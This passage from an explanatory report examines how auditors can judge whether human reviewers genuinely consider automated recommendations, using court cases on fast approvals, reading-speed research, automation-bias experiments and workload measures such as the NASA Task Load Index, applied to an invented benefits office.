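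Mr Carrascalao lost on a narrower argument, that the minister had paid only lip service to the letters from his lawyer and family. The letters came to a few pages, the department had summarised them, and nobody challenged the summary. The court held that its inference about the 370 pages as a whole did not extend to these few. The same limit applies in the benefits office. Forty seconds may be too short to consider a whole file, but that does not show that the reviewer missed the hospital letter on page two.

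### A summary in place of the file

Seven years later, Australia's highest court, the High Court, considered the case of a minister who had much more time but read much less of the file. *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024) concerned Joseph McQueen, an American who had asked the minister to restore his cancelled visa. His request and the other material came to 213 pages, including his handwritten plea, letters from his family, and a parole board's finding that he would not present an unacceptable risk to the community. The department added a 13-page submission summarising his case and 15 pages of draft reasons for refusing. The minister received the folder at about 10 am on 13 April 2021 and refused the request at about 4:20 pm the next day.

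*Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2022), an appeal in the Federal Court of Australia, concerned the lower courts' finding that the minister had read the submission and the draft reasons but none of the 213 pages. The time available could not have supported that finding by itself, and the minister argued on appeal that the trial judge had accepted there was adequate time to read everything. The appeal judges replied that he had much less than 30 hours, since he also had to fit in parliamentary business, a drive from Canberra to Sydney and a night's sleep, but they relied mainly on the folder.

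The folder opened with a page on which the minister was to circle an outcome, followed by the summary, a page for recording the decision, and then the draft reasons. "Sign here" tabs marked the places for his signature. There was no instruction to read the attachments, and nobody had marked any of them. The judges concluded that this arrangement encouraged him to treat the summary as sufficient. They also considered a photograph of the signed page in the open folder, resting on someone's lap in a car. It suggested haste, which they said would not have been enough by itself.

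The minister stated twice in his reasons that he had considered Mr McQueen's representations and supporting documents. The courts still found against him on the facts. He did not contest that finding in the High Court, which said the statement should not be accepted as accurate.

The minister still won. In a joint judgment, five of the seven High Court judges held that the law did not require him to read the originals. He could rely on the department's summary alone, provided it was accurate and gave a full account of the essential content. The lower court had objected that a handwritten plea may persuade a reader in a way that a typed summary does not. The High Court did not doubt this, but it classed such things as elaboration and further detail. AUSPUBLAW's *Departmental Advice in Ministerial Decision Making* describes the ruling as a restatement of orthodox principles.

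If a summary omits a material fact that the minister must consider, the minister has failed to consider it, and his ignorance of it does not make the decision valid. Mr McQueen's lawyers did not identify any such omission. The court also repeated a warning from Carrascalao that a summary may be unsuitable for an argument that would lose its force when summarised.

McQueen changes what an auditor should compare the review time with. The minister lawfully dealt with 28 pages rather than 241, and a benefits office could similarly argue that 40 seconds is plenty for its reviewers to read a good 100-word summary. That argument has two weaknesses. First, the High Court based its ruling on the relationship between a minister and a department, whose collective knowledge the law treats as the minister's own, and it did not consider clerks who rely on software. European regulators, as already noted,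 expect a reviewer to consider all the relevant data. Second, if the same system writes both the summary and the recommendation, any document it misreads will probably be misrepresented in both, and a reviewer who sees only the summary cannot notice the error. An office that wants to rely on summaries should therefore first check a sample of them against the full files.

Accepting other people's drafts without changes is also not conclusive evidence that a decision-maker failed to decide personally. In Folau, another visa case, the minister had signed draft reasons unchanged in a run of decisions, and the Federal Court of Australia dismissed the challenge to his personal decision. The High Court has said it is settled law that a minister may adopt a draft if it states his actual reasons. The trial judge in McQueen found that the minister had done this, and rejected the claim that he had rubber-stamped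 the department's work.

### Four seconds for a lawsuit

An American debt collection case is closer to the benefits office, because one person approved computer-generated documents from a queue. In 2011, the New Jersey law firm Pressler & Pressler sued Daniel Bock over a credit card debt. According to the court in *Bock v. Pressler Pressler LLP* (2017), a team at the firm first checked for obstacles to the lawsuit, such as a bankruptcy or an expired time limit. The team then filled in standard forms with the data on file and put the finished complaint in an electronic queue. One lawyer was responsible for approving the firm's New Jersey complaints, and computer records showed that he had Mr Bock's file open for four seconds.

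Mr Bock settled the debt case and then sued the firm under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a federal law against abusive and misleading collection methods. The issue was whether the firm could file a complaint without "meaningful attorney involvement". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Trade Commission supported him on appeal. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* (2015), they argued that by filing a complaint, a firm represents that a lawyer has reviewed the allegations and is reasonably knowledgeable about them.

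In 2014, the trial court in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* ruled for Mr Bock. The judge saw nothing wrong with automation or with leaving the preparation to staff. He acknowledged that people could reasonably disagree about how much a lawyer has to check, but held that "a four-second scan is not it". He did not need to set a minimum, because any sensible one would have been longer than four seconds.

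The firm's best explanation for the speed is that other people had already done the checking, leaving little for the lawyer to do. This resembles the minister's reliance on his department, but it failed here because the law required a lawyer to review the complaint even if others had prepared it. An auditor should therefore ask what a reviewer's approval is supposed to add before deciding whether earlier checks can replace it.

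The lawyer reviewed 673 cases that day and decided to proceed with 663, according to Mondaq's *Court Finds Lack of Attorney Meaningful Involvement Sufficient for Article III Standing*. An eight-hour day would have allowed an average of about 43 seconds per case, about ten times what the log recorded for Mr Bock's file. A caseload gives only an upper limit on the average time per case, so measuring the time actually spent requires a log of individual files.

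He also rejected ten complaints, or 1.5%, slightly more than the 1% that the benefits office's reviewers override. Yet the court found that he had not properly reviewed Mr Bock's complaint. The ten rejections may show that he occasionally noticed something on the screen, but they are little evidence of how he treated the other 663.

In November 2015 the firm urged the federal appeals court to reverse the ruling (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Third Circuit Mulls Over Definition of Meaningful Attorney Involvement*, 2015). The case went back to the trial court, which held in May 2017 that the lack of meaningful review had injured Mr Bock concretely enough for him to sue. That ruling was about his right to sue, so it did not make the standard of review more precise. The four-second finding comes from a trial-level court, and the facts were unusually clear because the lawyer himself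 testified to the figure (insideARM, *Attorney Meaningful Involvement Case Sent*).

### An average of 1.2 seconds

The best-known recent allegation of fast approval involves even less time per decision, and no court has yet ruled on what that figure means. The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to process claims. The news organisation ProPublica reported that over two months in 2022 the company's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients then sued. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) highlights the allegation that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month.

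These figures are consistent with each other. At 1.2 seconds each, 60,000 denials take 20 hours, which one person could easily do in a month, and 300,000 take 100 hours.

The plaintiffs infer from the average that Cigna failed to assess claims individually, as California law requires. They also allege, according to Akin Gump's *Cigna Faces Class Action Lawsuit Regarding Automated Claims Decisions* (2023), that the system lets doctors deny claims in batches. If so, the average cannot be read like the four seconds in Bock. A doctor who spends one minute on a batch of 50 claims averages 1.2 seconds a claim, whether they open none of them or read one carefully and ignore the other 49. The average is strong evidence that the doctors did not study most of the claims, but it cannot show how they handled any particular patient's claim.

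Cigna disputes this account. It called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said that the lawsuits rested on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The speed of the reviews could have an innocent explanation if doctors only had to check whether a procedure's code matched an accepted diagnosis, which would take little reading. But the plaintiffs say Cigna promised in its policies that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. If so, the explanation helps Cigna less, because a code comparison that needs no doctor is not the decision Cigna promised.

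NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) reports that a federal court in California allowed the case to proceed on 31 March 2025. The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) had listed six plaintiffs. Two remained after one of them withdrew under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August.

The two sides are still gathering evidence. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by 24 August, the date of their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In it, they asked the court to set a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class of patients, and March 2027 for the last written arguments on that request. The existing timetable set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case about PxDx is under way in Connecticut. The 1.2 seconds is a reported figure that no court has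 ruled on, and Cigna disputes the conclusions drawn from it.

### Why short times prove more than long ones

Any real consideration of a case takes some minimum amount of time. A reviewer who had less than that cannot have really considered the case, but having more time doesn't show that they did. None of these judgments treats adequate time as proof of consideration, and the lower courts in McQueen found that a minister who had more than a day had not read the originals.

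The judgments complicate this pattern, because the length of the file mattered less than the work the person had to do. The Carrascalao court focused on 41 of the 700 pages, and the judge in Bock did not need a long file. Times between four seconds and 43 minutes, such as the benefits office's 40 seconds, probably have to be combined with other evidence.

Whether ample review time is enough to win a case can depend on who has the burden of proof. In the Australian cases, the person challenging the decision had it, so a minister with plenty of time could say nothing and leave the challenger to find other evidence. The Amsterdam court that ruled on Uber's deactivated drivers counted the lack of proof of real human involvement against the company. An office with respectable review times might therefore win under the Australian approach but lose under the Amsterdam one.

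Review times are harder to interpret when the reviewer already knows the file. A benefits reviewer might spend ten minutes on a claim on Monday, ask for a missing document, and approve the refusal in 40 seconds on Thursday. That reviewer has done nothing wrong, but a log that times only the last step makes the review look careless. A reviewer who remembers Monday's file may also fail to notice that the new document changes the answer. To tell these cases apart, the office should record each time a reviewer opens a file and whether anything in it has changed since the last time.

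## Review time: whether there was time to decide, and whether it was used

The courts had to reconstruct review times from emails, testimony and old computer records. An office can measure them with its own software, but a logged time means little until someone has worked out how long a proper review takes.

### The least time a review can take

Reading takes up most of that minimum. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that rate, the 1,500-word file in the invented benefits office takes 6.3 minutes. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the file would take most of them 5 to 8.6 minutes. Older adults and people reading English as a second language are slower.

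Brysbaert shows that some of the evidence for the often-cited reading rate of 300 words a minute came from short, easy texts. In one test, students read about 309 words a minute while looking for the word that did not fit in each 30-word paragraph. On two similar tests with college-level text, students read only 212 and 154 words a minute. Reviewers do fairly similar work when they look for a detail that contradicts the recommendation. At 154 words a minute, the file would take almost ten minutes to read, though an office that wants a short minimum review time may be tempted to assume 300.

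Brysbaert found no evidence for separate reading speeds, apart from the difference between reading a text and scanning it for something. A reviewer can save time by scanning, but this mainly helps if they already know what they are looking for. A reviewer who scans for the date of a missed appointment may never notice the hospital letter that excuses it.

Reading speed also has an upper limit. Brysbaert cites a review by Rayner and colleagues, who explained why nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. At that speed, the file would take 90 seconds. An office can dispute whether its staff read 200 or 300 words a minute, but it cannot plausibly claim they read the whole file in less than 90 seconds.

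A full estimate adds the time it takes to open the documents and to think. If the file has five documents that each take five seconds to open, the minimum rises to 6.7 minutes, not counting time to think. An experienced reviewer can save time by skipping standard paragraphs, but to read a file in 3.6 minutes at average speed, the reviewer would have to skip about 640 of the 1,500 words. The office should check that the skipped passages never contain anything that matters.

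The office cannot calculate how long reviewers need to think, so it also needs to time a sample of careful reviews, like the trial runs the Dutch regulator suggests. It could take 60 past files covering the main kinds of claim, have senior staff agree on the right answers, and ask several reviewers to decide the files without a queue or a target. It should then discard the reviews that reached a wrong answer and take two figures from the rest. The median is the time managers have to provide for each review. The time within which the fastest tenth finished is a better minimum for judging individual reviews, because it shows how quickly a careful person can work. If the office used the median as the minimum, it would class half of its careful reviews as too fast.

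### Time needed, available and used

| | Time per file | Words a person can read in that time at 238 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to read the file | 6.3 minutes | 1,500 |
| Available | 3.6 minutes | about 860 |
| Used (median) | 40 seconds | about 160 |

A reviewer would have to read 417 words a minute, well above the usual range, to finish a whole file in the time available. Finishing it in 40 seconds would require 2,250 words a minute, more than twice the upper limit.

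Reviewers spend 40 seconds on a typical file, less than a fifth of the 3.6 minutes they have. The shortage of time may be part of the reason, since someone who cannot finish reading most files may stop trying. If the office disciplined reviewers for spending so little time but didn't give them more time per file, that cause would remain.

As in the court cases, the time a review needs depends on the task as well as the length of the file. The EDPS notes that it takes less time to check that a picture shows a person driving than to judge whether it shows an offence. If a benefits reviewer only has to confirm that a claimant is under the minimum age, 40 seconds may be plenty. The office should therefore write down the question its reviewers have to answer before calculating a minimum review time.

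### What to log

Many case-management systems store only the time of the final click. To measure review time, the office needs more.

| Event | What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Case opened | The time of every visit to the case | Starts the clock |
| Recommendation shown | The time when it is fully visible | Separates work done before and after seeing it |
| Document opened | Which document, for how long, and how far the reviewer scrolled | Shows what the reviewer cannot have read |
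| Idle time | Periods with no input, or with another window in front | Allows a correction for breaks and interruptions |
| Action | Approval, override or request for information, and any later reversal | Stops the clock |

A record of which documents the reviewer opened can be more informative than how long they spent on the case. If they spent ten minutes on it but never opened the hospital letter, those ten minutes are not evidence that they considered the letter.

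The definition of idle time should allow for reading, because people often read without touching the mouse or keyboard. A 300-word screen takes about 75 seconds to read at average speed, so software that counts 30 seconds without input as idle would subtract much of the reading time. The limit should be longer than a slow reader needs for the screen with the most text. Keeping the uncorrected times as well would let an auditor try a different limit.

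Measured review time depends on when the clock starts. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment on advice with explanations from a large language model, which appeared word by word. The researchers started the clock only when the whole explanation was visible, so they did not count any reading participants did before then. They timed people who saw only a prediction from the moment it appeared. An office that timed reviews this way and switched from predictions alone to word-by-word explanations could see its review times fall even if its reviewers behaved the same.

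A longer review time may also reflect a screen that makes information harder to find. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) compared two ways of showing people their surroundings, a flat map and an augmented-reality display that let them see through obstacles. Participants took longer with the augmented-reality display. When the researchers subtracted the time participants took to find at least two options, the remaining time no longer differed significantly between the displays among participants working without AI advice. The researchers acknowledge that this remaining time is an imperfect measure of how long people spent deciding. In the benefits office, the log of opened documents can similarly be used to roughly separate the time spent finding the papers from the time spent considering them.

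### The whole distribution

Average review time can hide large differences in the time spent on individual files. Suppose one reviewer spends 40 seconds on each of 90 files and half an hour on each of the other ten. The total is six hours, or an average of 3.6 minutes a file, which is exactly the time available. A colleague who spends 3.6 minutes on every file has the same average. Only the individual times reveal the first reviewer's pattern, which needs investigating because the reviewer may be sensibly saving time for difficult claims or may be neglecting 90 claimants.

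The office should therefore report the share of files reviewed in less than the minimum time, along with the median and the times at the fast and slow ends. In the invented office, a median of 40 seconds means that reviewers close at least 12,000 of the 24,000 files each month in less than half of the 90 seconds that the fastest conceivable reading would take.

Review times should also rise with the length of the file. At 238 words a minute, each additional 100 words takes about 25 seconds to read; the range for most adults is 20 to 34 seconds. If a reviewer spends the same time on a 3,000-word file as on a 500-word one, they are probably not reading the additional text. This comparison doesn't require knowing how long the reviewer takes to think or click, provided that time is similar for short and long files.

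Length is only one part of difficulty, and comparisons between reviewers can be badly unfair if the office ignores the rest. Suppose an easy claim should take one minute and a hard one five. A reviewer who spends exactly that long on 80 easy and 20 hard claims averages 1.8 minutes per claim, while one who does the same with 20 easy and 80 hard claims averages 4.2. The first looks more than twice as hasty, even though both give each claim the time it needs.

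Sorting the cases by difficulty requires a measure that does not come from the review times. The system's confidence score is a poor choice too, because it would class a confident mistake as an easy case, and quick approval does the most damage in those cases. The office could use features such as the type of claim, the number of documents and any contradictions between them, or have experienced staff rate a sample. In the X-ray experiment in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), two people rated on a five-point scale how hard each fracture was to see, and a third settled disagreements.

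### Why people answer quickly

People make more mistakes when they decide faster, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, describes it in animals from insects to primates. Speed alone is therefore a poor measure of ability. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* explains that more accurate answers require more information, which takes time to collect, and that people differ in when they stop collecting it, often without consciously choosing to. A reviewer who takes two minutes and makes some mistakes may be as capable as one who takes four and makes fewer. A timed trial that ignored accuracy would reward the reviewers who stopped earliest.

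Evidence-accumulation models describe this stopping point more exactly. They treat a decision as a running total. Each piece of evidence moves the total towards one answer or the other, and the person responds when the total reaches a boundary. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), which applies these models to people in traffic, describes the main quantities. The drift is the total's average speed and direction. The boundary is the amount of evidence the person requires. The starting point can be closer to one answer because of the person's expectations. In a simplified version without random variation, the decision time is the distance from the starting point to the boundary, divided by the drift, plus a little time for seeing the case and clicking.

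Suppose a benefits reviewer keeps a running total of points, approving at +10 and rejecting at −10. Every 20 seconds, the file provides one point in favour of the right answer. Starting from zero, the reviewer needs 200 seconds to reach either decision. The table compares this reviewer with three others.

| Reviewer | Starting point | Boundaries | One point every | Time to approve a right recommendation | Time to reject a wrong one |
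|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral and careful | 0 | ±10 | 20 seconds | 200 seconds | 200 seconds |
| Expects to approve | +8 | ±10 | 20 seconds | 40 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Easily satisfied | 0 | ±2 | 20 seconds | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Has a very clear file | 0 | ±10 | 4 seconds | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |

An approval after 40 seconds could therefore mean that the reviewer leans towards the machine's answer, that they need little evidence to decide, or that the case is easy. Comparing approval and override times helps detect a lean, because a reviewer who leans towards approval is quick to approve and slow to reject. Times don't distinguish a reviewer who needs little evidence from one with an easy case, but accuracy does, because real evidence is noisy and a reviewer who needs little of it will more often settle on the wrong answer. Noise also makes a reviewer who leans towards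 approval worse than the table suggests, since a small piece of misleading evidence can be enough for them to approve.

Van Maanen and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to two experiments with 46 participants each, recruited online rather than from hospitals. The participants saw 196 X-rays twice, once with advice supposedly from an AI and once with advice supposedly from people, and pressed a key to agree or disagree. The advice was right about 65% of the time in the first experiment and 60% in the second. Participants agreed with 26% of the wrong advice in the first experiment and 22% in the second.

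The researchers concluded that people leaned towards agreeing before they had weighed the image. When the AI's advice was wrong in the first experiment, for example, the model's estimated distance to agreement was 2.84 units, compared with 4.57 to disagreement. In the second, the figures were 3.03 and 4.43.

But this gap did not appear when the advice was right. The two distances were almost equal in the first experiment, and the distance to disagreement was shorter in the second. This is a problem for the researchers' explanation, because a lean that exists before someone looks at the image cannot depend on whether the advice will turn out to be right. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* warns of this circularity when it explains why modellers usually keep the boundary the same for different kinds of case. A prior lean is a plausible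 reading of the experiments, but they do not establish it.

The guide describes another possible mechanism, which Strickland and colleagues developed in experiments on air traffic control. Participants judged whether two aircraft would come too close to each other, sometimes with an automated recommendation. In this model, advice changes the drift instead of the starting point. When the automated aid was no more reliable than the participants, it mainly slowed the build-up of evidence against its recommendation. When it was more reliable than they were, it also sped up the build-up of evidence in favour. For the benefits office, this would mean a reviewer can start with an open mind and still give too little weight to the hospital letter.

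Van Maanen and colleagues found that participants took slightly longer over advice labelled as coming from an AI, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second, which the researchers attribute to caution. The results therefore don't imply that people trust machines more than other people. Participants also decided very quickly. The first experiment took 26 minutes, or about four seconds for each of the 392 answers, and a message urged them to hurry. The models help explain why a short review time has several possible causes, but they probably can't predict how long a reviewer will spend on 1,500 words.

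### Time limits and forced delays

To measure how time pressure affects reviewers, researchers have to vary the time reviewers are given. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked without AI, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In both rounds, half of the images had a time limit.

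The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases they replaced a correct estimate with wrong advice. This did not happen more often under time pressure, but the errors were larger. According to the team's earlier report, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), the average distance from the true value in these cases was 19.42 without a time limit and 27.79 with one. Reliance in these cases also rose from 0.58 to 0.65, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer completely).

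The comparison is based on only 38 cases, and Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier research disagrees about whether time pressure makes people rely more or less on automation. The result also applies better to some benefits decisions than others. A hurried reviewer could make a larger error in the amount of a payment, but a wrongful refusal is an error on a yes-or-no question, so it can't vary in size.

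Giving people more time does not guarantee that they use it to think. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an online experiment in which participants chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion with an explanation. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first, including one that made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. The analysis covered 199 people.

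When the AI was wrong, participants with the ordinary explanations chose its ingredient 64% of the time. With the three designs together, this fell to 48%, and the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. Among people who answered the same questions without any AI, that share was 49%. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, the designs made no significant difference compared with ordinary explanations.

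This is encouraging for an office that wants reviewers to look at the file before they see the recommendation, but it is weaker evidence for delay itself. The results did not differ significantly between the three designs, and the headline figures combine them, so they do not isolate the effect of the 30-second wait. The wait also came before the advice, when participants could still form their own answer. The experiment therefore provides no evidence for keeping an "approve" button inactive for 30 seconds after the recommendation appears.

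Reviewers can also spend their time on the wrong activity. In the 2026 experiment with language-model explanations, participants took much longer when the explanation was extremely persuasive, without a corresponding change in overall accuracy, although the times varied widely. A benefits reviewer could spend three minutes studying a fluent argument for refusal and none on the claimant's documents, which is another reason to log review of the documents separately.

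### How review times mislead

Experienced reviewers are often fast for good reasons. They know which page of the medical form matters and recognise standard letters at a glance. In the pathology experiment, participants with more professional experience depended less on the AI. The office should therefore compare experienced reviewers with their own times in the careful trial, and use planted errors to check whether speed makes them less accurate. Experience does not raise the upper limit on reading speed, though. An expert who finishes in 40 seconds has left most of the file unread, and it matters whether the parts they skipped were relevant to the decision.

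A slow review is even harder to interpret. A reviewer who takes twelve minutes may have struggled with a contradictory file, taken a phone call or gone to get coffee. The idle-time record shows some interruptions, but not when a reviewer is looking at the screen and thinking about something else.

Reviewers also do some work that isn't logged. They may ring an employer, ask a colleague about a rule or read an old paper file before opening the case on screen. The log overstates review time when someone opens ten cases in separate tabs, because all ten clocks run while the reviewer reads one. Adding up each reviewer's logged time for the day is a simple check for both problems. If the total exceeds the hours worked, the clocks overlap. If 100 reviews add up to little more than an hour, nearly five of the six hours available are unaccounted for. The office should spend a day watching how its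 reviewers work before it concludes that they were idle.

An office that finds very short review times would do better to send a sample of the unusually fast approvals to a second reviewer than to impose a minimum time. The second reviewer would decide each file without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's answer. A minimum time, like other targets, would distort the behaviour it measures. If the office blocked approvals for the first 90 seconds, reviewers who used to click after 40 seconds could wait for the remaining 50 or open the next file in the meantime. The average would rise, and the log would no longer contain the short times that had revealed the problem, although an auditor might still notice a cluster of approvals at 91 or 92 seconds.

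## Workload: whether the reviewer had capacity to spare

A reviewer may have enough time for one file and still review it badly because 60 more are waiting or the last 60 were tiring. Workload can also be too low, and the review time for a single case does not reveal either problem.

Researchers measure workload in four main ways, which differ a good deal in cost.

| Measure | What it involves | When to choose it |
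|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | Dividing the working time the cases require by the working time available | First, and in every audit, because it needs only caseloads and a realistic time per file |
| Self-report | Reviewers rate how demanding the work felt | To find out where strain comes from, or to compare two screens, shifts or types of claim |
| Secondary task | Reviewers also respond to a simple signal while they work | In a trial with past files, because it interferes with live cases |
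| Bodily signals | Sensors record pupil size, brain activity or similar | In laboratory research |

### Utilisation

Each reviewer in the invented benefits office has 360 minutes a day for 100 files. Utilisation is the number of files multiplied by the minutes each one takes, divided by 360. The result depends heavily on what a review is supposed to include.

| What the reviewer does with each file | Minutes per file | Minutes per day | Utilisation |
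|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all 1,500 words | 6.3 | 630 | 175% |
| Reads a 600-word summary | 2.5 | 252 | 70% |
| Reads the summary and thinks for 30 seconds | 3.0 | 302 | 84% |
| Spends 40 seconds, the present median | 0.7 | 67 | 19% |

At 175% utilisation, even diligent reviewers have to skip text, let a backlog grow or work unpaid hours. If they read whole files at 70% utilisation, each could take only 40 files a day, so the office would need 30 reviewers instead of 12.

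The 19% in the last row is how busy the reviewers would be if every review took 40 seconds. An office that reported only this figure could claim its staff have plenty of spare capacity when they are leaving most of the work undone.

The 70% figure comes from research on supervisory control, in which a person oversees machines that mostly run themselves. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In one experiment of this kind, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, and their performance fell significantly at 16.

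The 70% limit probably does not apply to desk work in the same way. Cummings and Mitchell explain that people can solve only one complex problem at a time, so when two aircraft need help at once, one has to wait. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings found that these waits were longer when operators were busier. A few minutes' delay can ruin a mission, but a reviewer can usually leave a benefits file until the afternoon and decide it just as accurately. The limit probably fits better where cases arrive in bursts and have deadlines, as when a bank's reviewers have minutes to release or block a suspicious payment. For the benefits office it is a sensible planning figure, but no evidence shows that reviewers become careless as soon as they exceed it.

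Capacity estimates also tend to be too high. Suppose a vehicle can run alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention. In theory, one operator can look after ten such vehicles. Cummings and Mitchell also count the time a vehicle spends waiting for the operator. If the average wait is two minutes, capacity falls to 9 ÷ (1 + 2) + 1, or four vehicles. In their simulation, including waits reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators did not notice that an aircraft needed them. Even in a highly automated version, where operators only had to step in for exceptions, capacity was 36% lower.

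An office might want to use a similar arrangement, in which the system decides most claims and reviewers handle only the ones it flags. Utilisation figures would then suggest that reviewers had capacity to spare, but they would leave out the claims that needed a reviewer and didn't get one.

### Asking the reviewers

An hour of easy claims and an hour of contradictory medical reports add the same amount to utilisation. The usual way to measure the difference is to ask the people doing the work how demanding it was, most often with the Task Load Index (TLX), a questionnaire that researchers at NASA developed in the 1980s.

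The NASA Task Load Index has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure (which NASA calls "temporal demand"), performance, effort and frustration. On each, the person marks a line divided into 20 intervals, which gives a rating from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so that a higher number always means more workload. NASA's manual warns that this order has confused some people.

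The person then sees the six factors in all 15 possible pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A factor's weight is the number of times it was picked, from 0 to 5. Multiplying each rating by its weight, adding the results and dividing by 15 gives the overall score. A reviewer in the benefits office who tries to read as much as possible might answer as follows.

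| Factor | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Mental demand | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Effort | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 940 |

The weighted score is 940 ÷ 15, or about 63, while the unweighted average of the six ratings is 46. Many researchers skip the weights and use the raw ratings, according to MeasuringU, a company that studies how people use products. An auditor who compares two TLX scores therefore has to check that both were calculated the same way.

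*Weight watchers*, a paper on the weighting method, points out that the method does not let people rate two factors as equally important. Someone who answers all 15 comparisons consistently always produces the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the example, time pressure counts five times as much as frustration even if the reviewer thinks the two are nearly equal, and physical demand does not count at all.

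The separate ratings are often more useful to an office than the total. A 90 for time pressure suggests that reviewers have too many files, while high frustration with little time pressure could mean that the screen is badly designed. Reviewers should give their ratings soon after a block of work. If that would interrupt them too much, they could do it later while watching a recording of their screen. NASA's manual reports that in two simulations, ratings people gave while watching a replay correlated highly with those they had given at the time.

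HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an expert review from a collection of research questionnaires, notes that the 1986 publication introducing this popular questionnaire reported a test of validity but no measure of reliability. Small differences between two reviewers' scores therefore deserve little weight, especially if each reviewer answered only once.

### Secondary tasks and bodily signals

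A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. In the detection-response task, which researchers often use with drivers, a person presses a button as soon as they notice a light or vibration that comes at irregular intervals. If the main task takes up most of their attention, they respond more slowly or miss the signal. The benefits office could compare two screen designs this way in a trial with past files. If reviewers find the same errors with both designs but respond to the light faster with one, that design probably leaves them more capacity.

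Slow responses are ambiguous, though, because a bored reviewer also misses signals. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control of Networked Unmanned Vehicles* (Hart, 2010) describes an experiment in which people listened for sonar targets while frequent, irrelevant tones played in the background. Their responses to the tones began to decline after two or three minutes, and the researchers used this decline as a measure of falling alertness. The light also adds to the workload it measures, because the reviewer has to attend to it.

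Bodily signals can indicate workload without requiring an extra response from the reviewer. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also react to screen brightness, which limits their use in an ordinary office. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. As a task becomes harder, slow theta waves at the front of the head tend to strengthen and faster alpha waves further back to weaken, so researchers can use the ratio of the two as an index of workload.

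*Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to connect such an index with reliance on AI. In the experiment, 34 participants identified objects in 240 distorted images while wearing an EEG cap. For each image, they first had six seconds to choose one of four answers on their own. They then saw the image again with an AI's answer, which was right 80% of the time, and could change their choice. For half of the images, a heat map showed which areas had influenced the AI. The researchers used the EEG from the first, unaided choice to sort each person's decisions into low and high workload.

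When their workload was high, participants' odds of resisting a wrong answer from the AI, rather than adopting it, were about a tenth of what they were at low workload. They were no more likely to accept its right answers, so they had not simply started to defer to it. People with the AI were more accurate than either alone at low workload, but did worse than the AI alone at high workload. The heat maps made no significant difference at either workload.

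The drop in resistance may be smaller than it looks. When a participant and the AI were both wrong but had chosen different answers, the researchers counted a switch to the AI's answer as overreliance, but excluded the case if the participant did not switch. People start with a wrong answer more often on hard images, so this rule alone makes overreliance look more common under high workload.

The workload in this experiment came from the difficulty of the images, and someone who cannot tell what an image shows has good reason to consider a second opinion, even when they are not tired. The experiment is therefore better evidence about claims that are hard to judge than about long queues of cases. In the pathology experiment, time pressure made the errors caused by wrong advice larger but no more frequent.

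Zhang and colleagues could not use text, because participants had to keep still and answer within a fixed time to keep the EEG signal clean. Their method therefore can't test how people review a 1,500-word file. Researchers have so far only proposed ways to measure reviewers' workload in practice. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) reports on a research seminar where one group suggested cognitive load as a metric for the people who oversee AI, alongside their knowledge, motivation and efficiency. Another group described the human problems of overseeing AI as "old human factors wine in a new bottle", which is a fair reason to take the older research on pilots and controllers seriously.

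### Too little to do

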